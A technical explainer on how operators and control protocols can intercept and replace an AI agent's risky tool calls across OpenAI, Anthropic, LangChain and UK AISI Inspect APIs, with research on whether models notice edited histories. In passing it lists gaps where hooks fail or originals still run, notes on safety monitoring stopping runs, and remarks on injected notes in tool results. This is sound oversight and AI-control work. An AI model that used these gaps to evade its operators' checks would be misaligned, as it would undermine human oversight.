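Like Google's Interactions API, OpenAI's Responses API keeps the model's reasoning separate from the tool call and, by default, stores the conversation on the company's servers. A controller that turns storage off and sends the history itself can probably replace the newest command. With storage on, OpenAI's copy already contains the original command, so the controller has to delete that command or branch the conversation from a point before it. For GPT-6.2 and later models, the API also checks the history that precedes each piece of reasoning, as Anthropic's does. If the check fails, the API removes the reasoning and continues without returning an error.

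Operators can't avoid hidden reasoning on the strongest recent models. According to OpenAI, Chat Completions doesn't support tool calls with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and clients can't turn reasoning off on either model. They can't turn it off on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol either.

### A list of typed items

The Responses API records a conversation as a list of items, each with a type. The disk agent's run needs four types: messages, reasoning items, function calls (OpenAI's term for tool calls) and function outputs. With storage off, the history would look like this after the controller has replaced the command:

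```json
[
  {"role": "user",
   "content": "The disk is 97% full. Free some space."},

  {"type": "reasoning",
   "id": "rs_1",
   "summary": [],
   "encrypted_content": "gAAAAAB..."},

  {"type": "function_call",
   "call_id": "call_1",
   "name": "run_shell",
   "arguments": "{\"command\": \"rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var\"}"},

  {"type": "function_call_output",
   "call_id": "call_1",
   "output": "/var is 88% full"}
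]
```

The `encrypted_content` field holds the reasoning behind the original command. The `summary` field is empty unless the client asks for a readable summary. The API returns each function call with a `call_id`, which links the call to its output, and an `id` for the item itself. The controller has kept the `call_id` and left out the `id`, because the server might use the `id` to look up the original call.

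Of these items, only the reasoning is encrypted. OpenAI's *Items* reference page says that messages with the assistant role are "presumed to have been generated by the model" in earlier interactions. This is an assumption rather than a check, so the client's label determines the apparent author. A controller can insert an assistant message written by a trusted model or a person, and GPT will receive it as its own earlier message. The quoted sentence doesn't mention function calls, which have no role label, but the model has little reason to think anyone else made the calls in its history.

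Clients can also write whatever function outputs they choose. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a tutorial for the older o3 and o4-mini models, the client asks o3 for the weather in Paris and sends back an invented temperature of 20 degrees as the function output. The model answers that it is about 20 °C in Paris.

Some assistant messages also have a `phase` field, which labels them as `commentary`, such as a note before a tool call, or as `final_answer`. If the disk agent writes "I'll delete the log directory now" before its call, the controller can reword the note because it is plain text, unlike the progress notes of the newest Claude models. The controller should keep the `commentary` label, because OpenAI warns that without it GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 can treat the note as the final answer and stop early.

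OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes three ways to continue a conversation. The client can resend every item, give the identifier of the previous response, or attach its request to a stored conversation.

### Resending every item

A client that manages its own history sets `store` to `false`. The API then returns each reasoning item with its encrypted content, and the client sends it back with the rest of the history. According to OpenAI's tutorial, the server decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it.

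The client has to send the rest of the conversation along with the encrypted string. In *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer expected the string to cover the model's earlier replies but found that the client had to send those too. This helps a controller, because the model has to get the command from the list the client sends.

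OpenAI's guides don't prohibit a different call after a reasoning item. The check on GPT-6.2 covers what comes before the reasoning, not the replaced command after it. If the server accepts the request, the agent reads its full argument for deleting the log directory, followed by the narrower command. This is the same contradiction as on Claude. OpenAI gives no example of an altered call, so an operator should test one before relying on this method.

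The controller can remove the contradiction by leaving out the reasoning item. OpenAI reported that including reasoning items improved results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by about 3%. That figure is for older models, and it appears to compare runs that kept their reasoning with runs that didn't keep any. Leaving out the reasoning from one step should usually matter less, unless the agent worked out its whole plan in that step.

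If the controller keeps the reasoning, the `reasoning.context` setting determines how long it stays in the model's context. With `current_turn`, the context includes only reasoning from the current turn, which lasts until the user writes again. With `all_turns`, it also includes reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models use `all_turns` by default, and GPT-6.1 Sol supports it. A controller could choose `current_turn` to remove the argument for the original command after the next user message, but this would also remove the rest of that turn's reasoning. Each response includes the mode the model used.

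### The pairing error

The server sometimes rejects a history with the 400 error message that a reasoning item "was provided without its required following item". In its guides, OpenAI tells clients to return all of a response's items in their original order, but it doesn't define the required item. Most of the evidence about it therefore comes from developers' reports, nearly all of them about models older than GPT-6.

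A controller could cause this error by deleting the disk agent's call but keeping the reasoning item before it. It should delete both.

It is less clear whether a controller can replace the call, and the result may depend on storage. Developers who investigated the error with storage on concluded that the server required a nearly exact copy of the original item, including its `id`. Another developer resent the full history by hand and kept getting the error until they set `store` to `false`. A likely explanation is that with storage on, the server can look up which item originally followed `rs_1`. With storage off, it has only the client's list, where a function call does follow the reasoning. To replace a call and keep its reasoning, a controller should therefore turn storage off before the run begins.

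The error can also occur without any editing. In *Responses API error with "type reasoning provided without its required following item"*, a developer using o4-mini found two reasoning items in a row in OpenAI's own log of the response. *Item &lt;id&gt; of type 'reasoning' was provided without its required following item* describes a GPT-5.2 user who got the error several times a day in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models. An evaluator should measure how often unedited runs fail before attributing the error to the controller.

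OpenAI's monitoring can also stop a run. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says that the company automatically checks agent work on GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, and that these checks can stop a conversation for review. An experiment that provokes dangerous proposals so that a controller can replace them might trigger these checks.

### Changing an older command

On GPT-6.2 and later models, the API removes a reasoning item if the client has inserted or edited anything before it. If the controller replaces the first of the disk agent's four commands, the agent loses its reasoning for the other three but keeps its reasoning for the original deletion, as on Anthropic's newest models.

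A controller is more likely to miss the loss of reasoning on OpenAI's API than on Anthropic's, which returns an error by default. On OpenAI's API, the request succeeds and the agent continues with less of its reasoning. The response lists the removed items under `input_transformations` and gives one of five reasons for each.

| Reason | When the API removes the reasoning | How a controller might cause it |
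|---|---|---|
| `prefix_mismatch` | Earlier content is new or different (GPT-6.2 and later) | Replacing an old command or rewriting its result |
| `end_user_mismatch` | The request has a different `safety_identifier`, a label for the end user (GPT-6.2 and later) | Adding the label to some requests but not others |
| `model_mismatch` | The new model is from another family or is less capable | Asking a smaller trusted model for a step |
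| `organization_mismatch` | The item comes from another organisation, or from another user's workspace | Continuing another laboratory's run |
| `turn_boundary` | The item is from an earlier turn and the model uses only current reasoning | Choosing `current_turn` |

OpenAI's check is more lenient about deletions than Claude's. OpenAI says that deleting whole items doesn't by itself cause a mismatch, provided the client leaves the remaining items unchanged. The controller could therefore remove the first step's reasoning, command and result, and keep the reasoning behind the next three steps. On Claude, removing the command and its result would invalidate all the later thinking.

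So on GPT-6.2 a controller can erase an old action without losing later reasoning, but it can't replace it with another action. The shortened history might still confuse the agent, because its reasoning for `mkdir /var/log/app` probably mentions the deletion. The controller could add a message at the end explaining what happened, since new items after the reasoning don't cause a mismatch either.

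OpenAI introduced the prefix check with GPT-6.2, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol should keep the reasoning that followed an old command even after the client rewrites that command. An evaluator studying retroactive edits could use those models, although the agent would then read reasoning about a deletion that is no longer in the history.

Rewriting an old command also prevents the server from reusing its saved work on the tokens that follow. If 200,000 tokens follow the changed command on GPT-6.1 Sol, the client pays about 50 cents to have the server process and save them again, instead of 2 cents to reuse the saved work.

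With asynchronous tool calling, which OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra, the model can keep working while the client runs a tool. If a controller substitutes a safer command, the agent may have written further reasoning based on its original call by the time the result comes back, which would make the edit retroactive. A controller that replaces commands should therefore make the agent wait for each result.

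### Continuing from a response's identifier

By default, OpenAI stores each response, and the client can continue from it by sending its identifier. After running the safer command, the client would send only this:

```json
{"model": "gpt-6.2-astra",
 "previous_response_id": "resp_1",
 "input": [
   {"type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_1",
    "output": "/var is 88% full"}]}
```

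The request doesn't include the command. The server takes it from `resp_1`, which still contains the original deletion, so this is an execution-only edit. OpenAI's guides don't describe a way to rewrite a stored response.

The controller can instead branch from an earlier response, as on Google's Interactions API. If the agent asked for the directory sizes in response A and proposed the deletion in response B, the controller continues from A and sends the sizes, a function call with the `.gz` command, and that command's result.

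OpenAI describes forking from an earlier response, and its reference lists function calls among the items a client can add. But its guides don't show a client adding its own call to a branch, so an operator should test this before relying on it. The controller must also resend any top-level instructions, because they apply only to the request that contains them. If the agent's first response contains the bad call, there is no earlier response to branch from, so the controller has to start again with the user's message.

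Keeping the reasoning from response B is harder. With storage on, a client can include a stored reasoning item by its identifier, but the pairing error is most likely when a different call follows that item. The client also can't switch to resending encrypted items partway through the conversation. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer requested the encrypted reasoning of a stored response and got an error stating that it was unavailable for "persisted responses".

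A developer using Microsoft's Azure version also couldn't find a way to remove reasoning from a stored chain. In *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -&gt; non-reasoning models*, the developer reported that the reasoning items didn't appear when the client listed the chain's inputs. A controller can branch off before a reasoning item, but it may be unable to delete the item and keep what follows.

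### Editing a stored conversation

A stored conversation is a longer-lasting object that can hold messages, calls, outputs and other items. A controller has more control over it than over a chain of responses, but can't edit an item in place. OpenAI's reference page *Conversations* shows that updating a conversation changes only its metadata, the labels a developer attaches to it. A client can add up to 20 items at a time, but can't specify where they go. It can also delete a single item.

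To edit the last step, the controller should only need to delete items and add new ones. When the disk agent proposes the deletion, the stored conversation ends with the user's request, the reasoning and the call. The controller deletes the reasoning and the call, then adds the `.gz` command and its result. New items presumably go at the end, so the new command takes the place of the old one and the history is consistent. If the controller deletes only the call, the original reasoning comes before a different command, and the next request might fail with the pairing error.

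If the agent had already taken three more steps, the same method would put the replacement after them. The record would show the agent recreating the log directory, restarting the application, clearing the cache and only then deleting the compressed logs. To restore the order, the controller would have to delete the three later steps and add them again, or create a new conversation. The controller probably couldn't carry over the reasoning from those steps, because OpenAI doesn't release the encrypted form of stored reasoning. Even if it could, the prefix check on GPT-6.2 would reject that reasoning.

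Turning storage off for individual requests might be a cleaner method. In *"Conversations" issue with "store": false*, a developer reports that a request that uses a stored conversation but sets `store` to `false` gets a response without adding anything to the conversation. The developer considered this a fault, but a controller could use it to request a proposal, inspect it and add only the approved version to the conversation. OpenAI might change this behaviour, so the controller should check the conversation's contents after each request.

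Developers have also reported problems with stored assistant messages:

- In *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item*, a developer reported that an assistant message they had inserted became corrupted after the next response. Another developer's test in the same thread seems to contradict this, because the model could still quote the inserted message.
- *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5* concerns the part of OpenAI's agent toolkit that manages stored conversations. The developer saw earlier assistant items disappear with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but not with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.2.

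Neither report covers GPT-6, but both are reasons to retrieve the stored items after an edit. Otherwise, an evaluator might attribute a change in the agent's behaviour to a replacement that the model never received.

### Having the model write the safer command

The controller can get a safer command with matching reasoning by discarding the first proposal and resending the earlier history with a new constraint.

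The controller could put the constraint in the top-level `instructions` field, for example "At this step, delete only compressed logs", and leave it out of the next request. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 models receive these instructions after the rest of the input, so the server can still reuse its work on the earlier history when they change. It's less clear whether removing them later counts as a change before the new reasoning. The controller can check by looking for `prefix_mismatch` in the next response. Even if the reasoning is kept, it might mention an instruction that the agent can no longer see.

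The controller could also use the `allowed_tools` setting, which limits the tools the model can call in a request without changing their definitions. If the operator has defined `delete_compressed_logs`, the controller can make it the only tool available for the new proposal and allow the general shell again afterwards. The `tool_choice` setting can also force a call to a particular function, which Anthropic's newest models don't support.

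### Compaction

OpenAI's version of compaction replaces much of a long history with an encrypted item. OpenAI says this item preserves the important earlier state and reasoning in fewer tokens and isn't meant for people to interpret. In OpenAI's sample output, the user's message is still readable and a single encrypted item follows it.

According to an earlier version of the guide, which a developer quotes in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction kept all user messages word for word and replaced the assistant's messages, tool calls, results and reasoning with one encrypted item. The current guide says only that the compacted history can include some of the original items. It tells clients of the separate compaction service to return the output exactly as they received it.

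Once the disk agent's command is inside the encrypted item, a controller can't read it, replace it or delete it separately from the rest. Anthropic's server-side compaction at least produces a summary that the controller can read before the agent continues. On OpenAI's API, a controller that made an execution-only edit can't tell whether the compacted history describes the original deletion, the safer command or a mix of both.

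The controller should therefore finish its edits before compaction starts. A client can start compaction in three ways:

- **Automatically.** The client sets a token threshold. When the conversation passes it, the server compacts the history during a response and then continues generating, so the controller may have no chance to step in.
- **On request.** The client adds a `compaction_trigger` item at the end of its input, and the API returns the encrypted item.
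- **Separately.** The client sends the whole history to another address, `/responses/compact`, and uses the result as the start of its next request.

The last two suit a controller better because it can wait to request compaction until it has corrected the newest command and checked that the history is consistent.

A client that keeps its own copy of the full history can still correct a mistake after compaction by discarding the encrypted item, changing the command in the full copy and compacting again. On GPT-6.2, the prefix check would remove the reasoning after the changed command. Changing the old command without discarding the encrypted item would probably have no effect, since OpenAI allows clients to drop everything before that item.

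### Handing a step to another model

If the trusted model in a handover comes from another company, the controller can't supply that model's reasoning as an encrypted OpenAI item. It can include the model's visible text as an assistant message, which GPT will probably treat as its own.

An OpenAI model may be able to use another model's reasoning, but only if both are in the same family. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can use each other's reasoning, but they can't share it with GPT-5.5 or use GPT-5.5's. OpenAI doesn't list which GPT-6 models can share reasoning. Since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are separate families, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 might be separate too.

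When a client switches models within a family, the API removes reasoning if the new model is less capable and keeps it if the new model is more capable. As with Claude, this works well when the trusted model is the weaker one. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra runs the disk agent, GPT-6.2 Sol is the trusted model and both belong to the same family. Sol would write the `.gz` command without seeing Astra's reasoning, and Astra could then read Sol's. On GPT-6.2, both models' requests would need the same `safety_identifier`, and the controller couldn't insert or edit anything before Sol's reasoning when Astra resumes. If the controller had shown Sol the rejected command as a separate item, deleting that item afterwards shouldn't by itself make the API remove Sol's reasoning, but the reasoning might still refer to the command.

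Switching to a trusted model that doesn't reason can cause an error if the history contains reasoning items. In *Switching model with Responses API breaks multi-shot context*, a developer quotes a 400 error message with instructions to remove those items before using such a model. A controller that sends its own history can leave them out of the trusted model's request and restore them when the agent resumes. A controller that uses a stored chain would have to send the trusted model a separate history without reasoning, then add the trusted model's call to a branch of the agent's chain.

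## Changing a tool call after it is proposed and before it runs

A controller can protect the disk agent's log directory with an execution-only edit, which changes the command that runs but leaves the model's message in the history as it is. This works wherever the operator's own software runs the tools, even if the provider stores the conversation. The client also returns every thinking block with the history that produced it, as Anthropic requires on its newest models.

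Several agent frameworks support changing a tool call before it runs. They differ in which version of the call they show the model afterwards and whether they indicate that it was changed.

### Where a controller can step in

Anthropic's Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, offers two places. One is a hook, which is code that runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop. A `PreToolUse` hook runs after Claude has written a call but before the call executes, and it can return changed arguments in a field called `updatedInput`. In Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, an example hook adds `/sandbox` to the front of the path whenever Claude writes a file. For the disk agent, the hook would return this:

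```json
{"hookSpecificOutput": {
   "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
   "permissionDecision": "allow",
   "updatedInput": {"command": "rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var"}}}
```

The other place is `canUseTool`, a function the SDK calls when an action needs permission. It can also return changed arguments, but it doesn't run for calls that a rule or permission setting has already approved. Anthropic recommends a `PreToolUse` hook for checks that must cover those calls.

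LangChain pauses the agent and lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject a call, or answer in place of the tool. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, has a `modify` decision similar to LangChain's edit. Inspect's built-in human reviewer has no way to type in a new call, so only an approver written in code can use `modify`. That approver can change the call's arguments but can't switch to another tool.

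OpenAI's Agents SDK also pauses before sensitive calls, but OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes only two decisions, approve and reject. A developer who wants to run a narrower command than the model proposed can make the change in the tool's function, which is ordinary code that receives the model's arguments.

### Which call the model sees

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* is the most explicit about this. After an edit, the original call stays in the model's message. Before the tool's result, LangChain adds a note telling the model that a human reviewer replaced the call, that the recorded version is "not the one that executed", and which arguments ran instead. Developers can reword or remove the note. An operator who uses a program to edit calls should probably reword it, since no human made the change.

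LangChain shows this behaviour in its per-call mode, which reviews each call separately. It doesn't specify whether the default mode, which reviews all of a turn's calls together, also keeps the original call in the record. If the default mode doesn't keep it, the standard note would be wrong, so an operator should check the stored messages.

By default, when an application approves a tool call with changes, Claude sees the result "but isn't told you changed anything", according to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*. Anthropic doesn't say directly which version of the call stays in the history. It is probably the original, because Anthropic says that in auto mode, where a server-side check reviews risky calls, the server reviews the input Claude wrote and not a version changed by a hook. Logging one request to the API would show which version is kept.

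In Inspect, how a changed tool call is recorded depends on who runs the agent's loop. If Inspect runs the tools itself, the recorded model output keeps the original call, and a separate log entry holds the arguments the tool ran with. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* does not mention telling the model about the change.

Inspect can also test agents that run their own loop, such as Codex. With these agents, it sits between the agent and the model and changes the call in the model's response before the agent receives it. The agent presumably stores the changed call and sends it back with the next request. This makes `modify` an edit to the history, so each provider's rules on reasoning apply to it.

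| Mechanism | Call the model sees afterwards | Whether the model is told |
|---|---|---|
| Claude hook or `canUseTool` | Probably the original | Not by default |
| LangChain edit, per-call mode | Original | Yes, unless the developer removes the note |
| LangChain edit, default mode | Not documented | Yes, unless the developer removes the note |
| Inspect `modify`, tools run by Inspect | Probably the original | No message documented |
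| Inspect `modify`, agent with its own loop | Probably the changed call | No message documented |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Original; there is no edit decision | Only if the call is rejected |

### What a silent change does to the disk agent

The disk agent proposes deleting the whole log directory and then reads that `/var` is 88% full, when it had reason to expect a lower figure. It might naturally respond by running the same command again.

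The controller replaces the command a second time, but the compressed logs are already gone. The shell finds no matching files and passes the pattern to `rm` unchanged. The agent then reads an error that `rm` can't remove `/var/log/app/*.gz`, a pattern the agent never typed, and `df` prints 88% again.

LangChain advises reviewers to edit arguments conservatively, because a significant change may make the model reconsider its approach, run the tool several times or take unexpected actions. The guide for its JavaScript version, *human in the loop*, repeats the warning. Neither guide gives measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens or how large a change has to be to cause it. The standard note includes an instruction to the model not to issue its original call again, which suggests that LangChain considers repetition a real problem.

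A change is less likely to cause confusion if the controller applies it to every related command. In one of Anthropic's examples, the application replaces `/tmp` with `/tmp/sandbox` in shell commands. If Claude creates a file in `/tmp` and later lists the folder, both commands use the sandbox, so the list includes the file. The example hook that adds `/sandbox` changes only writes. If Claude then tries to read the file at the path it originally requested, it won't find it, although the result of the write gives the new path.

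Even the `/tmp` example mishandles some commands. If Claude notices the sandbox and starts using `/tmp/sandbox/a` itself, the application changes that path to `/tmp/sandbox/sandbox/a`. The TypeScript version also replaces only the first `/tmp` in each command, so `cp /tmp/a /tmp/b` would copy the file out of the sandbox.

The disk agent's edit can't be made uniform in this way unless the controller fakes the output of every later command that would show the directory still exists. A `PostToolUse` hook can replace a tool's output before Claude reads it, so the controller could report 61% instead of 88%, but the next unaltered `df` result would contradict that. Anthropic points out that replacing the output changes only what Claude sees, because the command has already taken effect.

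### Rewriting the record

Putting the `.gz` command into the history removes the mismatch with the result, though not with any reasoning that the API keeps.

A hook has no documented way to rewrite the call in Claude's message. To rewrite it, the operator needs a program that builds the API requests, or one that intercepts them, as Inspect does for agents that run their own loop.

Rewriting suits experiments in which the model must treat the safer command as one it wrote. It is less useful to an operator who only wants to protect the logs, because telling the agent about the change would not harm the task.

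### Explaining the change

An explanation needs no access to earlier messages and works with stored conversations. LangChain puts it before the tool's result. In Claude Code, a `PostToolUse` hook can add it through a field called `additionalContext`. For the disk agent, the text could be:

"The operator's software ran `rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var` instead of the requested command. The directory `/var/log/app` still exists."

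Without the second sentence, the agent would have to work out what the change means for its plan, and it might still try to recreate the directory.

This method is weak because a tool's result is an unreliable place for instructions. An attacker who can write to a file the agent reads could include the same kind of note. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can ignore even a genuine system message in a tool's result, and LangChain's standard note may have the same problem. It contains an assurance that the change was authorised and an order not to repeat the call, and an injected message might well contain both. It is probably safer to state plainly what ran than to give the model an order.

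LangChain's `respond` decision skips the tool call and returns the reviewer's text to the model as a successful result. If a reviewer used it to refuse a deletion by writing "Please leave the directory alone", the agent could take that text as the output of a deletion that had worked. LangChain tells reviewers to use `reject` for refusals.

### Refusing the call and asking for another

A refusal leaves the record accurate, and the model's next call comes with reasoning to match. If *d* is the refusal message, the model continues from

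next step ~ *M*( · | *h*, *r*, *u*, *d* )

and nothing in that history contradicts anything else.

The rejection message can redirect the agent as well as stop it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude tries to delete files and the application replies that the user wants them compressed into an archive instead. The disk agent's controller could write, "Keep the directory. Delete only the compressed logs." OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a `message` option for the same purpose, which sets the rejection text for a particular call.

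If the controller refuses a tool call, the operator pays for another model request and can't choose the new command. The agent may propose an equally harmful command written differently, so the controller has to inspect each attempt. The refusal also shows the agent what the controller blocks, which matters if the operator is testing whether the agent would try to get around the controller.

For agents with their own loop, Inspect instead responds to a rejected tool call by asking the model for a new response and passing only that one to the agent. Rejecting one call discards all the calls in the same response, including harmless ones, and three rejected responses in a row end the test run. UK AISI set this limit because a model could otherwise keep proposing rejected calls forever.

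This hidden exchange could cause problems on Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic checks each thinking block against everything before it. Claude writes the replacement's reasoning after reading the refusal, but the agent's copy of the history omits both the refusal and the rejected call. When the agent sends this shorter history, the thinking block should fail the check unless Inspect restores the missing messages. GPT-6.2 should be less affected, since OpenAI's check allows whole items to be deleted.

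In Claude Code's auto mode, if a hook returns changed input without a permission decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call because the server reviewed only what Claude wrote. In some sessions, Claude can then issue the changed call itself so that the server can review it. If Claude repeats the changed call exactly in its next response, Anthropic says the hook can still block it but can't change it again. The disk agent would then write the `.gz` command itself, so the record would be accurate.

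When the change would be as large as the disk agent's, refusing the call is usually best outside an experiment. Changing the call and explaining the change is better if another attempt would be slow or the safe command is urgent. Silent changes are best kept for details the agent has no reason to notice, such as a time limit on a command.

### When the original command runs anyway

A controller can return a safer command and still fail to stop the original from running. *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*, a user's report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a hook that changed the instructions for a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts. The subagent still received the original instructions, and Cursor showed no error. The report covers only one tool in version 2.4.37, but it is a good reason to check which call ran.

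Claude Code has several documented gaps of its own:

- **Other tools that run commands.** Claude can start shell commands with a tool called Monitor. A hook that matches only the Bash tool can block those commands but can't rewrite them. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude uses PowerShell, and a hook that matches only Bash never runs.
- **Hooks that fail.** An SDK hook that runs out of time blocks the call. One that fails in another way can let the call run. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added an `onFailure: "block"` setting for such failures.
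- **Postponed decisions.** A hook can return `defer` to pause a run until somebody has reviewed the call. Claude Code ignores this if Claude makes several calls at once, and the call then goes through the usual permission checks.

A less obvious gap in LangChain is that it ignores the reviewer's answer if the call no longer needs review when the run resumes. Developers can supply a condition that decides which calls need review, and LangChain checks it again at that point. Suppose the condition requires review for deletions except during a nightly maintenance window. If the disk agent's deletion pauses just before the window and the reviewer answers during it, LangChain runs the original command, even if the reviewer rejected it.

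Inspect is stricter and doesn't run a call if an approver alters it in place without declaring a modification, or if the modified arguments don't survive conversion to the tool's own data types. For tools that Inspect provides to an agent with its own loop, permission covers only the approved arguments, so by default the agent can't run the original call instead.

### The RTK report

One user's report suggested that a hook could break a Claude conversation even though it changed only a tool call. The program RTK uses a `PreToolUse` hook in Claude Code to rewrite shell commands so that their output takes up fewer tokens. For example, it turns `ls -la` into `rtk ls -la`.

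The user had thinking turned on and got Anthropic's "cannot be modified" error. Claude Code resent the same message with every later request, so those requests failed too. The user suspected that RTK's hook had altered the assistant message while rewriting a call, but had not proved it.

The hook probably did not cause the error directly. It passes changed arguments to Claude Code, which builds the request to Anthropic. If the message did change, Claude Code probably changed it, perhaps while applying the hook's edit. The error also concerns the thinking blocks, which RTK does not need to change.

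A bug in Claude Code versions 2.1.154 and 2.1.155 reportedly produced the same error without any hook. It could alter thinking blocks in long conversations with Claude Opus 4.8, and version 2.1.156 fixed it. This bug could explain the report if the user had one of those versions, but neither the user's version nor the cause has been established.

The answer matters for controllers that edit the history themselves, because if Claude Code put RTK's command into the message and left the thinking blocks intact, the error would be evidence that Anthropic's server also checks the call. A developer could check whether the blocks were intact by running the same task with and without the hook on one version of Claude Code, then comparing the thinking blocks in each request with those the API returned. Anthropic presents changed input as a normal feature, so many more users would presumably have noticed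 if every such change broke the conversation.

Another RTK user reported the opposite problem, in which Claude Code ran the original command even though the hook had returned a rewritten one. The hook had left out the permission decision, and the session approved shell commands automatically. Anthropic says changed input should apply even without a decision. A controller can avoid relying on this by returning `allow` with the safer command, as in the disk example.

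### Tools that the provider runs

These methods work only if the operator's software receives the call before it runs. Providers also offer tools that run on their own servers, such as web search. With these, the client can receive the call and its result in the same response. In that case, a controller can stop the agent from continuing but can't change the action, because it has already run.

Either the provider or Inspect can connect to a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside services. If the provider connects, it calls the server's tools while the model is still generating its response. UK AISI says Inspect can't approve those calls, so Inspect raises an error if an evaluator combines a server connected this way with any approval policy, even one that covers only other tools. The evaluator can have Inspect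 connect to the server instead, so that its calls can be reviewed.

OpenAI lets developers require approval for MCP tools that OpenAI calls itself. The run then either pauses for a person to decide or gets an immediate decision from the developer's code. OpenAI describes options to approve or reject the call, but none to edit its arguments.

A single approval may also cover several actions. OpenAI's computer tool, which lets a model operate a mouse and keyboard, can put more than one action in a call, such as moving the pointer and clicking, so a reviewer should look at the whole list.

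An operator who runs the MCP server can still make an execution-only edit, no matter who calls the server. If the disk agent's shell is a tool on that server, the server receives the request to delete the directory and can run the `.gz` command instead. It can also include an explanation of the change in its result. The provider's record keeps the original call.

| Where the tool runs | What a controller can do before the action |
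|---|---|
| The operator's program | Change, refuse or allow the call |
| An MCP server run by the operator | Change or refuse the call on the server |
| An outside MCP server called by OpenAI, with approval required | Refuse or allow the call |
| An outside MCP server called by the provider, without approval | Nothing |
| The provider's server, such as web search | Usually nothing, except withhold the tool from the start |

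### Agents that the provider runs

With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the agent's loop as well as the model. The operator can't change the agent's original system prompt during a session, but can send a `system.message` event with new instructions that apply to that turn and all later ones.

A permission policy determines whether the agent's built-in tools run without asking. On 4 November 2026, Anthropic changed its setup assistant to give new agents the `auto` policy, labelled "Judge risky actions", by default. A developer can choose to let the tools run without asking, but a built-in tool could then finish before the operator's software could act. Even under `auto`, Anthropic presumably judges the risk, not the operator. An operator who needs to replace commands could leave the built-in shell turned off and give the agent one through the operator's MCP server.

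Claude Code can also run in the cloud, with the same hooks as on a developer's computer. But cloud sessions don't read the settings file in the developer's home folder. A controller set up only in that file wouldn't run in a cloud session, so the disk agent's original command could run without the controller reviewing it.

Anthropic has also restricted hooks in cloud sessions of Cowork, another of its agent products. Since 30 October 2026, a hook there can no longer approve an MCP call by itself in auto mode, and Anthropic's classifier or a permission prompt decides instead. Since 9 November, a `PostToolUse` hook can no longer replace a user's answer to Claude's question or the plan in the result of Claude's planning tool, so Claude reads the originals.

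## How models act on a history they did not fully write

Once a server accepts a replaced command, the agent might carry on from it, run the original command again, or tell the user that somebody has interfered. Researchers have mostly tested related cases, in which they inserted sentences into a model's earlier replies, gave one model another model's unfinished run, or deleted an agent's reasoning while keeping its actions. The newest models tested for whether they notice text they didn't write are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so current models may notice more.

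### Detection when asked

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model disavowed the word as an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, at a point before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier computations, not only on how odd the word looked. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly.

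G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. For example, they asked it to think of a food, began its reply with "Haggis is", and afterwards had it report whether somebody had supplied the opening. Across five subjects, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then overwrote its stored representation of the original request with one from a request that fits the opening, such as "Describe haggis". The probability fell to 0.16 for one subject and below 0.01 for the rest. It fell even when they did the overwriting after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it has to report.

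Both experiments concern a few words of visible text. A replaced command may be easier to catch if the API keeps the original reasoning, because the model, when asked about the command, can read what it had meant to do.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on eight models. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other answer and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

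Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of insertions in visible reasoning, 35% at the start of a reply and 9% when the inserted text was a complete earlier reply. It never identified its own text as inserted. The complete reply is the closest of these to a replaced command, because in both cases the model continues after a finished step.

These rates are low partly because the model had to answer at once. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 reason first, or explained how people insert text, its balanced accuracy on complete replies rose from near chance to between 69% and 72%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on inserted and genuine text, so guessing scores 50%.)

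Style was a strong clue for Claude models. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose nearly fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not rise for Gemini 3 Flash. When the writer of the inserted text had five of Opus 4.5's genuine replies to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. A controller could likewise give its trusted model a few of the agent's own commands to imitate, although a shell command has less room for style than a paragraph does.

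An evaluator can learn little about hidden reasoning from the figure for reasoning. Clients can't write Claude's real thinking, so the researchers put thinking tags in the visible reply. When Opus 4.5 explained its detections in that condition, it cited structural oddities, mainly the tag itself, 97% of the time.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

Models that can detect a change rarely mention it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues took 198 existing conversations, replaced one assistant message in most of the test versions, and told 14 models to continue naturally. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering, out of 38,808 collected in total.

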